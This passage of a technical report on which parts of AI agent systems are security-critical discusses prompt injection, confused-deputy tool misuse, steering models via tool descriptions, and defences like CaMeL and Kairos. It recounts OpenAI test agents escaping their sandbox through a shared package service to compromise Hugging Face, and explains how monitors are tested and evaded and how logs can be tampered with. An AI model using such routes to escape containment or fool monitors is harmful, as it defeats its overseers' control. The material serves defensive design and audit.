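On three of these occasions, the change may be outside the component, so a review of the component's own history would miss it. Engineers can catch some of these changes by adding the six questions to every change-impact analysis. They should also apply the test to the whole system before each major release, because a supplier may have changed something without telling them.

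CrowdStrike's kernel driver and Cloudflare's global network of proxies had acted on the companies' files from the start, so applying the test honestly once, before the files' first release, would have been enough to class them as privileged.

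## Which parts of an AI agent system are privileged?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, send e-mail, run programs or pay bills. The model only produces text, and other programs carry out the actions it requests, often with passwords and network access that the model doesn't have. Those programs, the rules that limit them and the services they share are all privileged. The model is also privileged for any requirement that no other component enforces.

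### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a clerk asks a hospital's agent to pay a supplier's e-mailed invoice for infusion-pump batteries. The hospital requires the agent to pay only approved suppliers, and never more than $5,000 at once. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network.

| Step | What happens | What a fault could cause |
|---|---|---|
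| User's request | The clerk types the request | If the software mistakes pasted text for typed text, a stranger's words get the clerk's authority |
| Context window | The system combines the request with the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the e-mail | The model may follow an instruction in the e-mail |
| Proposed action | The model names the payment tool, an account and an amount | The account or amount may be wrong |
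| Policy check | A program compares the proposal with the approved accounts and the limit | A forbidden payment goes through, or all payments stop |
| Tool wrapper | A program outside the sandbox sends the payment order with the hospital's banking key | The wrapper can make any payment the key allows, whatever the check decided |
| Sandbox | The sandbox keeps the agent's own programs away from the key and the bank | A program written by the model could pay the bank directly and skip the check |
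| Outside service | The bank pays and returns a receipt | The payment may go astray, and text in the receipt can influence the model's next action |

For the rule about approved suppliers, the privileged components include the policy check, the list of accounts, the wrapper and the sandbox. The model is not privileged for this rule, because the check blocks payments to unapproved accounts whatever the model proposes. But if two approved suppliers have each sent an invoice for $3,000 and the model picks the wrong one, the check lets the payment through. The model is therefore privileged for the requirement that the hospital pays the bill the clerk meant, just as the pump's display was privileged for the requirement that the pump delivers the rate the nurse meant.

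### A context window has no partitions

A language model processes its context window as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which includes the developer's instructions, the clerk's request and the supplier's e-mail. Anyone who can put text into the e-mail can therefore try to give the model instructions, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, contrasts a model's context window with ordinary computer memory. An operating system can mark an area of memory as writable or executable but not both, which stops many attacks that make a computer run incoming data as code. A context window has no such marking. Developers can put labels around untrusted text and train the model to ignore instructions inside them, but the model still has to interpret the labels,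 and persistent attackers have repeatedly got past these defenses.

One test suggests that marking untrusted text may achieve little on its own. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office-style tasks and 629 cases in which an attacker has planted instructions. GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's goal in 47.0 per cent of cases without a defence and in 49.2 per cent when the untrusted text was marked. Marking also made little difference for two other models.

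Shared context also makes it hard to limit a review after a change. In separation logic, the frame rule keeps a proof valid when other parts of memory change. No equivalent rule exists for text in a context window. If the hospital adds a tool that reads suppliers' websites, the payment tool's code doesn't change, but text from those sites can now influence the model when it proposes a payment. In Bate and Kelly's classification, this is an architectural change.

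Engineers can try to track which text influenced a model's output, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that they can currently do this only by assuming that every input did. Once the model has read one stranger's e-mail, everything it writes counts as untrusted, and a strict policy would block much of its legitimate work.

Some agents also save notes for later conversations, so the shared state lasts beyond a single task. The same paper describes a past vulnerability in ChatGPT's Mac app that allowed text in a document or website to add an instruction to the app's saved memories. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker.

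### The confused deputy

A tool wrapper can cause harm even when it works as its programmers intended. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own access to do something for a caller who lacks that access. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic case. A compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory, which also contained the billing file. A user who could not change the billing file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

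*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access to the personnel database for administrative work, but the employee does not. If the agent answers, the employee gets data through the agent's access. A filter for injected instructions would not catch this, because no attacker has injected any.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies three ways in which agents differ from the compiler. A model's decisions depend on its prompt and vary by chance. Authority passes through a chain of people, agents and services. A harmful request can arrive inside a document instead of as an explicit command. In the paper's example, a user lets an agent summarise invoices, but a message in the inbox asks for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning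 that its own permission was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it can check who is calling but not what the user allowed.

A check on each call can prevent this, but developers may have to add it themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents, which were LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let developers choose which tools a model may use, but by default none checked whether the values in a call were permitted before running it. A model with access to a refund tool could therefore name any correctly formatted account. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher and covers specific versions of the code, so later versions may differ.

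Mellafe Zuvic also built a check that compares each call with fixed lists and limits. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, but an earlier prototype had let one through. The prototype accepted "not a number", a special value computers use for undefined results, as a payment amount because a simple comparison with the limit did not reject it. A few lines that compare two numbers can therefore be among the most privileged code in an agent system.

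Connections between agents and tools can create the same problem. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found that MCP servers, which wrap tools, commonly obtain permission once and store it. If a server does not check who is calling, any agent that can reach it over the network can act with the first user's permission.

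A new credential or a new set of callers is therefore a reason to test a wrapper for privilege again. Owners can also reduce the risk by giving the wrapper less access. If the hospital's banking key works only for payments to approved accounts, a wrapper that mishandles a request cannot use the key to send money to a thief.

### Editing a tool's description

A model chooses a tool by reading a description written in ordinary language. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), researchers gave models a choice between tools that did the same thing and edited only the descriptions. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used a tool more than seven times as often when its description had an added sentence calling it the most effective and urging its use whenever possible. Newer models may be harder to sway, but they still choose tools from descriptions.

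Suppose the hospital has two payment tools, one that pays immediately and one that waits for a manager's approval. A programmer rewrites the first tool's description to sound more helpful, and the agent starts paying most bills without approval. Reviewers who checked only the code would have found no change.

A policy check limits the damage, because a description can make the model request a tool more often but cannot give the model permission to use it. In this example, the check itself would have to require the manager's approval. Without such a rule, the description is privileged and needs the same review as the code. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a proposal for linking an agent's security controls, includes digests of the approved tool manifests in its trusted computing base. A manifest is a file that declares what a tool is, and a digest is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the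 file, so the system can detect a manifest that nobody has reviewed.

### Moving the separation outside the model

If a context window cannot be partitioned, designers can use two models with separate contexts and put ordinary software between them. CaMeL, a design from 2025, works this way. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its parts, which would handle the hospital's invoice as follows:

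1. A planning model reads the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, but not the e-mail. It writes a short program that finds the e-mail, extracts the account and amount, and makes one payment.
2. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the account and amount, it passes the e-mail to a second, quarantined model that has no tools.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before the payment, it checks whether the policy allows a value from an e-mail to be used there.

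An instruction in the e-mail to make a second payment has no effect, because the program contains only one payment. The e-mail can still supply a false account number for that payment, so the hospital also needs a policy that checks the number against its approved list.

CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, but reports differ on how much it reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports comparable task performance. Hempel and colleagues measured a much larger loss when they compared it with their own system, Kairos. Each cell in the next table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

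| Agent's model | No defence | CaMeL | Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0%, 82.7% | 0.2%, 38.0% | 2.7%, 85.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3%, 87.0% | 0.4%, 40.4% | 1.3%, 84.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3%, 29.8% | 0.0%, 26.5% | 2.4%, 32.3% |

Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once, with CaMeL's policies switched on and nobody available to approve blocked actions. An office where staff can approve payments might have fewer failed tasks, but the staff would spend time on approvals.

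Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without optional policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write its program before it receives any tool's output, which seems to be easier for stronger models. It also needs the output's format in advance, so the researchers had to add the format to every tool description.

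The benefit may also be shrinking. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent on average, but GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as general immunity, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, and in large-scale tests adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested.

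CaMeL protects one agent at a time. When one agent delegates work to another, text that the first agent treated as data can become part of its request to the second, whose planning model then treats it as an instruction. Each agent can therefore satisfy CaMeL's guarantee while the whole system violates it. Bate and Kelly warned of the same problem in modular safety cases. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents a separate channel for untrusted data, which stopped the remaining attacks in their tests but lowered the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 percentage points.

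Kairos puts the boundary around the whole agent, which runs in a virtual machine. It checks every file change and network request that leaves the machine, whether a tool or a program written by the model caused it. A policy allows some of these effects and refuses others. Kairos holds the rest while the agent continues on a provisional copy, and a separate language model later decides whether to release them. When the researchers disabled this last stage and refused everything the policy didn't clearly allow, GPT-4.1 completed only 42.7 per cent of the ordinary tasks. Most of Kairos's advantage over CaMeL in completed tasks therefore depends on the separate model's decisions.

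### What designers choose to trust

Moving the separation outside the model makes other components privileged. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, has a trusted computing base that includes its own interpreter, the software that distinguishes typed from pasted text, the list of sensitive tools and the audit log.

Recent papers disagree about what else is privileged. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted and relies on the software around it. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) also treats the model's output as untrusted but lists far more supporting components, including the person who approves an action. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a check to an existing harness,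 the program that assembles the model's context and passes on its tool calls. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) puts all language models outside the trusted part, whereas *AgentKernel* (2026) puts some inside and acknowledges that its trusted part is large.

The last column of the next table is an inference from each definition.

| Work | Trusted computing base | After a model update |
|---|---|---|
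| Dehghantanha | Model weights, system prompt, tool-execution layer, stored secrets, index of internal documents | Renew the security evidence for the model and everything that relies on it |
| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | Host operating system, sandbox, policy, reference monitor | Keep the security argument, retest the agent's tasks |
| Hempel and colleagues, *KAIROS* | Isolation layer, monitor, host | Keep the argument for confinement, measure again how well the system sorts good actions from bad |
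| Zhang, *Agent libOS* | Runtime, host software, approving person, Python interpreter, storage, and the graphical interface if enabled | Keep the argument for the access checks, test whether people still judge the model's requests well |
| Zhang and colleagues, *AGATE* | Decision program, adapters, policy, approval records, evidence store, and the parts of the harness they need | Keep the argument unless the harness changed too |
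| *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* | Policy engine, mediation layer, sandbox controls, audit system | Keep the argument unless a policy relies on the updated model |

Dehghantanha's survey includes the model in the trusted computing base but also calls it an untrusted generator of code whose output needs checking. These descriptions are consistent if "trusted" means "relied upon", as Lampson uses it. The agent still relies on the model, since an attacker who replaced the weights could make the agent misbehave in ways that the other checks might miss.

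If the model is classified as trusted, its owners would have to repeat every test of how it responds to attacks after each update. Engineers can check a new version of a kernel against its specification, but nobody can write such a specification for a set of weights, and a small amount of further training may change the model's behaviour on any input. Even after repeating the tests, the owners would have evidence only about the attacks they tried.

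If the model is untrusted, the security argument has to hold for any model, including a hostile one, so it still holds after the model is updated. Similarly, a new fast sorting program needs no new proof in Sha's design. Hempel and colleagues claim that Kairos has this advantage over defences built into an agent's own software, whose guarantees have to be re-established whenever the agent changes.

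The advantage is limited, because Kairos guarantees that nothing leaves the virtual machine without a decision, whatever the model does, but not that the decision is right. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Hempel and colleagues varied the agent's model and the deciding model, and scored each pair by multiplying the share of ordinary tasks completed by the share of attacks that failed. Scores ranged from 68.8 to 93.1 per cent, so replacing either model calls for new measurements. Kairos also lets through all traffic to the company that runs the agent's model. The guarantee assumes that this company does not help the attacker, so switching providers changes one of its assumptions.

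An update can also increase the number of bad requests that reach the same check. In a companion benchmark that Mellafe Zuvic reports, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in about 60 per cent of trials on average, and 15 flagship models in about 19 per cent, with wide variation in both groups. If an owner switches to a cheaper model, the policy check might receive three times as many bad requests, and three times as many might get through.

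A more capable model may make fewer mistakes but be better at finding faults in the sandbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that designers should treat the model as a possible attacker of the trusted computing base, just as a kernel must withstand any request from a hostile program. A proof about the sandbox still applies when the model is replaced by a stronger one, unlike evidence that last year's model failed to break out.

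The lists in the table also depend on where each paper draws its boundary. Zhang and colleagues admit that AGATE still depends on the rest of the harness, even though they leave it out of the trusted computing base. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* places classifiers outside its trusted part but lets some policies rely on a classifier's output, such as whether a file is sensitive. If a wrong output would let the file leave the hospital, the classifier is privileged for the requirement that the file stay there, even if the diagram puts it outside the trusted part. A longer list such as Zhang's may be a more complete account of a similar system, so a short list is not a good reason for owners to choose a design.

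### A package service shared by isolated runs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), each training or test run had its own container, in which the agent could use programs such as a command line and Python. Some runs needed extra software packages, so OpenAI provided an internal package service, a copy of the commercial product Artifactory, so that the containers didn't have to contact public sites.

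The package service had three properties that undermined the isolation:

- **Common credentials.** Many runs used the same credential, so it could not show which run had made a request.
- **Writable storage.** Agents could write to the service as well as download from it, and agents in other runs could read what they had written.
- **Network reach.** The service could contact the internet, while the containers had no direct access.

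The service was a utility for installing software, but it connected every run to the others and to the outside world. Three of the six questions in the test for privilege would have revealed these connections: what the service can read, what it can write, and who acts on its output. Like the print spooler of the 1970s, the service handled material from both sides of a boundary.

OpenAI found signs of trouble before the intrusion. On 5 and 6 July it took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and restricted the requests that agents could make. Testing resumed on 7 July, and Hugging Face was compromised between 11 and 13 July. The rebuilt service still had a route to the internet and storage that agents in different runs could change. OpenAI could have listed those two connections in advance, though it could hardly have listed the previously unknown vulnerabilities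 that the service also contained.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the incident does not show that software boundaries can never contain a capable model, because the boundary in this case was incomplete. Nothing checked the requests that the service sent on the agents' behalf, its storage linked runs that should have been separate, and it had more network access than package downloads required. This is a fair account of the design, but one incident cannot show that a complete boundary would have contained the model. The paper acknowledges that containment is hard to build when it depends on large, general-purpose services. Such a service is too large to meet Anderson's third requirement, so it is a poor choice for enforcing isolation.

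OpenAI's report sets out several changes to the architecture, some of them still in progress when it appeared in August:

- Research systems may contact only a restricted set of approved destinations, and the restriction also covers indirect routes through shared services.
- High-risk runs have no internet access of their own, direct or indirect. Where a workflow needs web content, they can use only a service that supplies stored copies.
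- Untrusted code from a model runs in a virtual machine, which separates it more strongly from the host computer.
- Two separate sets of network controls apply to each high-risk run, one at the sandbox and one across the whole cluster of computers.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these runs can still reach.
- New controls should stop a run, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits.

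OpenAI also plans to test these controls continuously with its own models. Unlike the repairs of early July, the changes address the indirect routes as well as the particular faults in Artifactory. Their strength depends partly on whether the two sets of network controls can fail separately. If both took their approved destinations from the same file, one wrong entry would open a route through both, so that file would need the strictest review.

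## How should AI monitors and logging be verified when they change?

Some AI agent monitors apply fixed rules, and others are language models. Engineers can prove that a changed rule still enforces a written requirement, but they can only test a changed model on a sample of cases, and most updates call for a fresh sample. Logging needs strict review too, because the log contains sensitive data and people rely on it to find out what an agent did.

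### A policy with a machine-checked proof

Suppose the hospital's agent may upload status reports to a supplier's website but must never send out the patient list. It uploads a harmless report, overwrites that file with the patient list, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, so a monitor that checks each command separately cannot allow the first and block the second.

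*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based monitor that solves this problem by tracking where data came from. Tether runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system, records what the command asks the operating system to do, and holds back its network traffic. It translates the recording into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload, and checks these against a policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

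Each file is labelled Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in increasing order of confidentiality. The agent has its own label, T, which rises to match the most confidential data it has read. A copy gets at least the label of the original. In the hospital's case, copying the patient list into the report makes the report Sensitive, so the policy blocks the second upload.

The policy that the researchers tested has 24 rules. They proved that it meets seven requirements, using Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One requirement is that Secret data never reaches an agent that starts without any. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

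1. At the start, T is at most Sensitive.
2. Only two actions can change T, which are reading a file and receiving data from the network. The policy allows them only if the data's label is at most Sensitive.
3. The new T is the higher of the old T and the data's label. Both are at most Sensitive, so the new T is too.

T therefore stays at or below Sensitive after any number of allowed actions, even if a hostile model chooses them. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean checks every step, so nobody has to trust that model. After a rule changes, engineers run the proof again. If the proof fails, they can repair it or look for a sequence of actions that breaks the requirement.

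### What the proofs leave out

Tether's proof covers abstract actions, so it applies to a real computer only if the translation from commands to actions is correct. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation but did not prove it correct. They generated random chains of file operations, carried out each operation by a randomly chosen method, and compared Tether's decision with the correct one. They also had an AI agent try to get past the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions, as they fixed gaps such as the handling of hard links (second names for the same file).

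The guarantee also depends on the operating system, the tracing program, the network proxy and Lean. A Linux update that added a new way to move data between files could break the guarantee without affecting the policy or its proof. The proof holds for any starting labels, so the hospital can relabel a file without a new proof, but if someone labels the patient list Public, Tether will let it out.

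Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks and compared Tether with Auto Mode, a language-model monitor in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Ordinary runs wrongly blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy in its instructions | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

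The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs in which Tether can model every action. In 28.2 per cent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the other, a monitor would have had to judge the meaning of the content, which no formal monitor can do. For example, it would have had to recognise a malicious edit to a file the agent was allowed to change. The researchers had also refined the policy on benchmark runs, so its false-alarm rate may be higher on new work.

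Other machine-checked proofs have similar limits. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) considers a monitor that withdraws tools when an agent first reads untrusted text. If the monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, and never restores one, the instruction cannot leak anything that the same agent wouldn't leak while ignoring the instruction. The theorem covers a wide range of model behaviour, so an ordinary model update doesn't invalidate it. But it assumes that each injected instruction causes a single call, and that the model's timing doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's replies. A monitor that refuses every call would also satisfy the theorem, so engineers have to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

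*PerMIT* proves that untrusted text from an agent's memory reaches a sensitive tool only after an approver has confirmed the exact value. The approver may be a language model, and the proof assumes that its decisions are right. An approval remains valid for later uses of the same value with the same tool. If a faulty version of the approving model accepted a thief's account number, replacing the model would not cancel the approval, so the owners would also need to recheck old approvals.

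### Monitors that are language models

Designers use language models to answer questions such as "does this payment fit what the clerk asked for?" because nobody can write a complete specification for them. *AgentKernel* uses one model to filter hidden instructions out of incoming text, and another to judge whether an ambiguous or high-impact action matches the user's goal. Both models are privileged, because a wrong answer can let in a malicious instruction or allow a harmful action.

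The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who understands what these classifiers flag can write text that they miss, and that one model's mistake could spread to other parts of the system. They have not yet established how well either model withstands attacks, and they have not machine-checked the system's other security claims.

The paper leaves both models out of its main list of trusted components, although it later counts them as trusted. An owner who used the list to decide what to retest after an update would miss the models.

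*AgentKernel* limits the damage by applying fixed rules first and consulting the second model only about cases the rules refer to it. The researchers ask whether better rules could make that model unnecessary. Removing it would also make updates less work, because engineers can recheck rules far more easily than they can retest a model.

### How many test cases an update needs

Suppose engineers test a model-based monitor on n independent attacks and it catches them all. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below p, they need enough cases to make that chance at most 5 per cent:

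`(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)`

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no misses | Cases for twelve updates a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 3,588 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 35,940 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 359,472 |

If a person needs five minutes to prepare and check each case, the 35,940 cases in the middle row take 2,995 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. The team could reuse old cases, but only if nobody has adjusted the monitor to pass them. Once developers rewrite its instructions to catch the cases it missed, its score on those cases no longer indicates how it will do on others.

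A single miss raises the number of cases required from 299 to 473, or from 2,995 to about 4,740. Good monitors will often fail the original test, which allows no misses. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.05 per cent, half the permitted rate, has a 78 per cent chance of missing at least one of 2,995 cases. A team that wants good versions to pass reliably needs to plan for a larger sample that allows a few misses.

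Testing twelve updates also raises the chance that one passes by luck. If 12 versions each miss exactly 0.1 per cent of attacks, the chance that at least one passes the 2,995-case test is 46 per cent. The team should therefore record every version it tests, including the failures.

By the same formula, Tether's 344 blocked attacks would show only that its miss rate on similar attacks is below about 0.9 per cent. Even that limit is too low, because the attacks came from at most 85 different malicious tasks. Tether's proof is stronger evidence because it covers action sequences that nobody has tested.

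### When an attacker chooses the cases

The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble the cases the monitor will face. Test writers often break the first assumption by rewording the same few attacks. Suppose they write 50 versions of each of 60 attacks, making 3,000 cases, and the monitor catches either every version of an attack or none. They then have only 60 independent cases, which can rule out a miss rate of about 5 per cent but not 0.1 per cent.

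An attacker breaks the second assumption by searching for requests the monitor misses. If the monitor misses one kind of request in 1,000, an attacker who tries 1,000 kinds at random has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then reuse it, so nearly all their later requests may succeed, even though the measured miss rate of 0.1 per cent was correct for randomly chosen requests.

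Limiting the number of attempts helps more here than a larger test would. If the system suspends an account after three refusals, the chance that an attacker finds a gap within three random attempts is 0.3 per cent. But an attacker with a thousand accounts, or a private copy of the monitor to practise on, could get around the limit. Owners of a model-based monitor should also have testers attack each new version, adjusting their attacks based on its output, and should keep fixed limits on the most harmful actions, such as large payments.

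### Which changes need new evidence

A new monitor model may miss attacks that the old one caught, even if it does better on average. The company that hosts a model may also replace it without changing its name, so owners should request a fixed version where they can.

A few sentences in a prompt can change a monitor's behaviour as much as a new model might. When Sistla and colleagues added Tether's policy to Auto Mode's instructions, its false alarms fell from 155 to 55 and its misses rose from 29 to 37. Auto Mode can give different answers about the same run, so the small rise in misses may be chance, but the fall in false alarms is too large for that.

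Many monitors give each action a suspicion score and stop actions that score above a threshold. If engineers have saved the scores from the last test, they can work out the effect of a new threshold without running the monitor again. If the scores are unchanged, lowering the threshold cannot cause new misses but may cause more false alarms. Engineers need new evidence about misses to justify raising it.

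A change in input format can make a monitor misjudge payments even if nobody has edited the monitor. For example, the payment tool may start giving amounts in cents instead of dollars, or put a long invoice before the account number, so that a monitor that reads only the beginning misses the number. Engineers can convert old test cases to the new format, but they should also test cases that were not possible in the old one.

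When the watched agent model is replaced, the new one makes different mistakes and may do more of its work inside scripts. Auto Mode caught no attacks hidden in scripts, because the command line did not show what the scripts would do.

Rule-based monitors need less new evidence after some of these changes. Tether's proof holds for any monitored model, but its false-alarm rate may change when the model does. Seventeen of its 74 false alarms came from broad searches that opened confidential files unnecessarily, and a new model might search that way more often. If one run in 10,000 is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 4.7 per cent already means about 470 wrongly blocked runs for each attack.

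### Agreeing changes and tests in advance

FDA faces a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI, because manufacturers want to retrain the models without applying for permission each time. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, describing the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan. FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

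The hospital could write a plan like this for its payment monitor. The plan might allow the team to retrain the monitor on new invoices and set the threshold anywhere from 60 to 80. Each new version would have to catch all of 2,995 new attacks and wrongly stop fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary payments. The team could not use a version that failed, or relax the test after seeing the result. Using the monitor for a new kind of transaction, such as salaries, would be outside the plan and need a full review.

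The comparison with medical devices is limited because attackers change their methods to evade a monitor, while X-rays don't adapt to the software that reads them. A test that was adequate in January may be too easy by June. A plan for a monitor should therefore require newly written attacks and have an expiry date. The hospital would also need someone outside the monitor's team to approve the plan, because no regulator would normally do so.

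### Why the log is privileged

An agent's log can contain patient records, private messages and, if programmers are careless, passwords. Investigators use it to reconstruct accidents, and staff may rely on it to decide whether the agent can keep working. Both secrecy and accountability therefore depend on the logging program, which makes it privileged even without a flaw like the one in Log4j that let attackers run code.

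The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. But *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the law doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A hospital that wants to prove a person approved every payment has to decide for itself what to record and who should record it.

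Zhao also wants each run's record to identify the model, the tool descriptions and the controls in use, such as the approval step and the policy. Without these details, investigators cannot tell which version of a monitor approved a payment, or whether anyone had tested that version.

### What a hash chain detects

Append-only storage accepts new entries but does not let ordinary users change or delete old ones. A hash chain lets a reader check that nobody has done so anyway. It uses a hash function, H, to calculate the same kind of fingerprint that reveals an edited tool manifest. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the previous one:

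`h_i = H(h_(i−1) || m_i)`

Here m_i is entry number i, h_(i−1) is the previous fingerprint, and || means joining the two. If someone changes a $3,000 payment in entry 2 to $300, the entry no longer matches its fingerprint. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate that fingerprint and every later one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' access from a separate machine, also numbers the entries. Its checking program recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first missing number, broken link or altered entry.

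A chain can still be valid when the log is wrong:

| What happened | Does the chain reveal it? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an old entry without recalculating the chain | Yes | The chain itself |
| Someone removes the most recent entries | No | An entry count and latest fingerprint stored elsewhere |
| An administrator rewrites the log and recalculates the chain | No | An earlier fingerprint held by another party |
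| The program never records an action | No | A separate record of the action |
| The program records something false | No | A separate record of the action |

The second row follows from the formula, because the first 90 entries of a valid 100-entry chain are also a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genetic designs produced by AI agents, acknowledges this problem and the one in the third row. Its log can use a secret key in the calculation, which stops someone who can write to the storage but lacks the key from rewriting the log undetected. Anyone who controls both the storage and the key can still do so.

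An append-only log that the operator runs alone still requires others to trust the operator, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes. Regularly sending the latest fingerprint to someone outside the operator's control remedies this. The interval matters because, if the hospital sends a fingerprint every hour, an intruder who takes control at 10:50 can rewrite everything since 10:00 without contradicting the outside copy.

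### Comparing the log with another record

The 2026 paper on *Agent Flight Recorder*, a tamper-evident log for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal, so some events may never reach the log. To find missing entries, an auditor needs a record that the agent doesn't write.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external e-mail. The auditor has the agent's log, the mail gateway's list of deliveries and the authorisation server's list of approvals. For one e-mail with an attachment, all three records match. For a second, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, and the gateway's list shows a delivery, but the server's list has no approval. If the server's list is complete, this e-mail disproves the claim. For a third, the server's records from that hour no longer exist, so the auditor cannot reach a verdict.

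The hospital could compare its agent's log with the bank's statement in the same way. This would reveal payments that the log omitted and logged payments that may have failed or never happened. The two records need a shared transaction number for each payment, because two payments of $3,000 on the same day are otherwise hard to tell apart. The comparison cannot reveal an action that neither party records.

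Engineers can also use this method after changing the logging program. They send known actions through a test system, confirm that each appears exactly once in the log, then alter and remove entries to test whether the checker detects the changes. They should also run the new checker on old logs, because every old entry may look altered if a software update reorders the fields before calculating the fingerprint.

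### Credentials and redaction

The logging program's account should be able to add entries but not read, change or delete them. Investigators need a separate read-only account, and the account that stores fingerprints outside the hospital should belong to someone else. The agent should have none of these credentials. If one account had all these permissions, anyone who stole it could read the patient records and then delete the evidence.

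Privacy rules may require the hospital to erase personal data, but deleting an entry would break the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive text and storing it outside the chain, which covers a fingerprint of the text and the decision about the action. The program can later erase the encrypted text and add an entry recording the erasure without breaking the chain.

A fingerprint can reveal a short secret. If a patient number has eight digits, someone who obtains its fingerprint can calculate the fingerprints of all 100 million possible numbers and find the match. Designers can prevent this by including a random secret in each calculation and destroying that secret when they erase the text. Passwords should never reach the log. The program that removes them needs strict review, because a mistake could leave a password in the log or remove the account number that investigators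 need.

### Should work stop when logging fails?

If the log fails, the hospital can let the agent continue without a record or stop it until the log recovers. If the hospital stops the agent, a full disk or an attacker who floods the log can halt all the agent's work, much as a full log blocked changes to the toy pump's rate. The log then becomes privileged for availability as well.

Whether a system should keep acting when its logging fails depends on the action. A supplier can usually wait an hour for payment, so an agent should not pay unless it can first record what it intends to do. It should then record the bank's answer. If the system fails between these two entries, staff can see from the first that they need to ask the bank whether the payment went through. An infusion pump, however, should keep delivering a drug that the patient needs, store the records in its own memory and sound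 an alarm.

Temporary local storage also gives the hospital's agent some time, since storage that holds 10,000 entries fills in about 83 minutes if the agent produces two a second. During that time, the hospital could let the agent keep reading and summarising documents but hold all payments. An intruder on the agent's machine could alter the stored entries before they reach the main log, so the agent should not write to that storage under its own account.

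## When is reviewing everything alike the better choice?

Uniform review is the better choice when reviewing the privileged components separately would cost more than it saves, or when engineers would too often mistake a privileged change for an ordinary one. The example of the pump with six applications on one kernel shows how owners can estimate when either condition holds. The pump's prices below are invented.

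### Pricing the two policies

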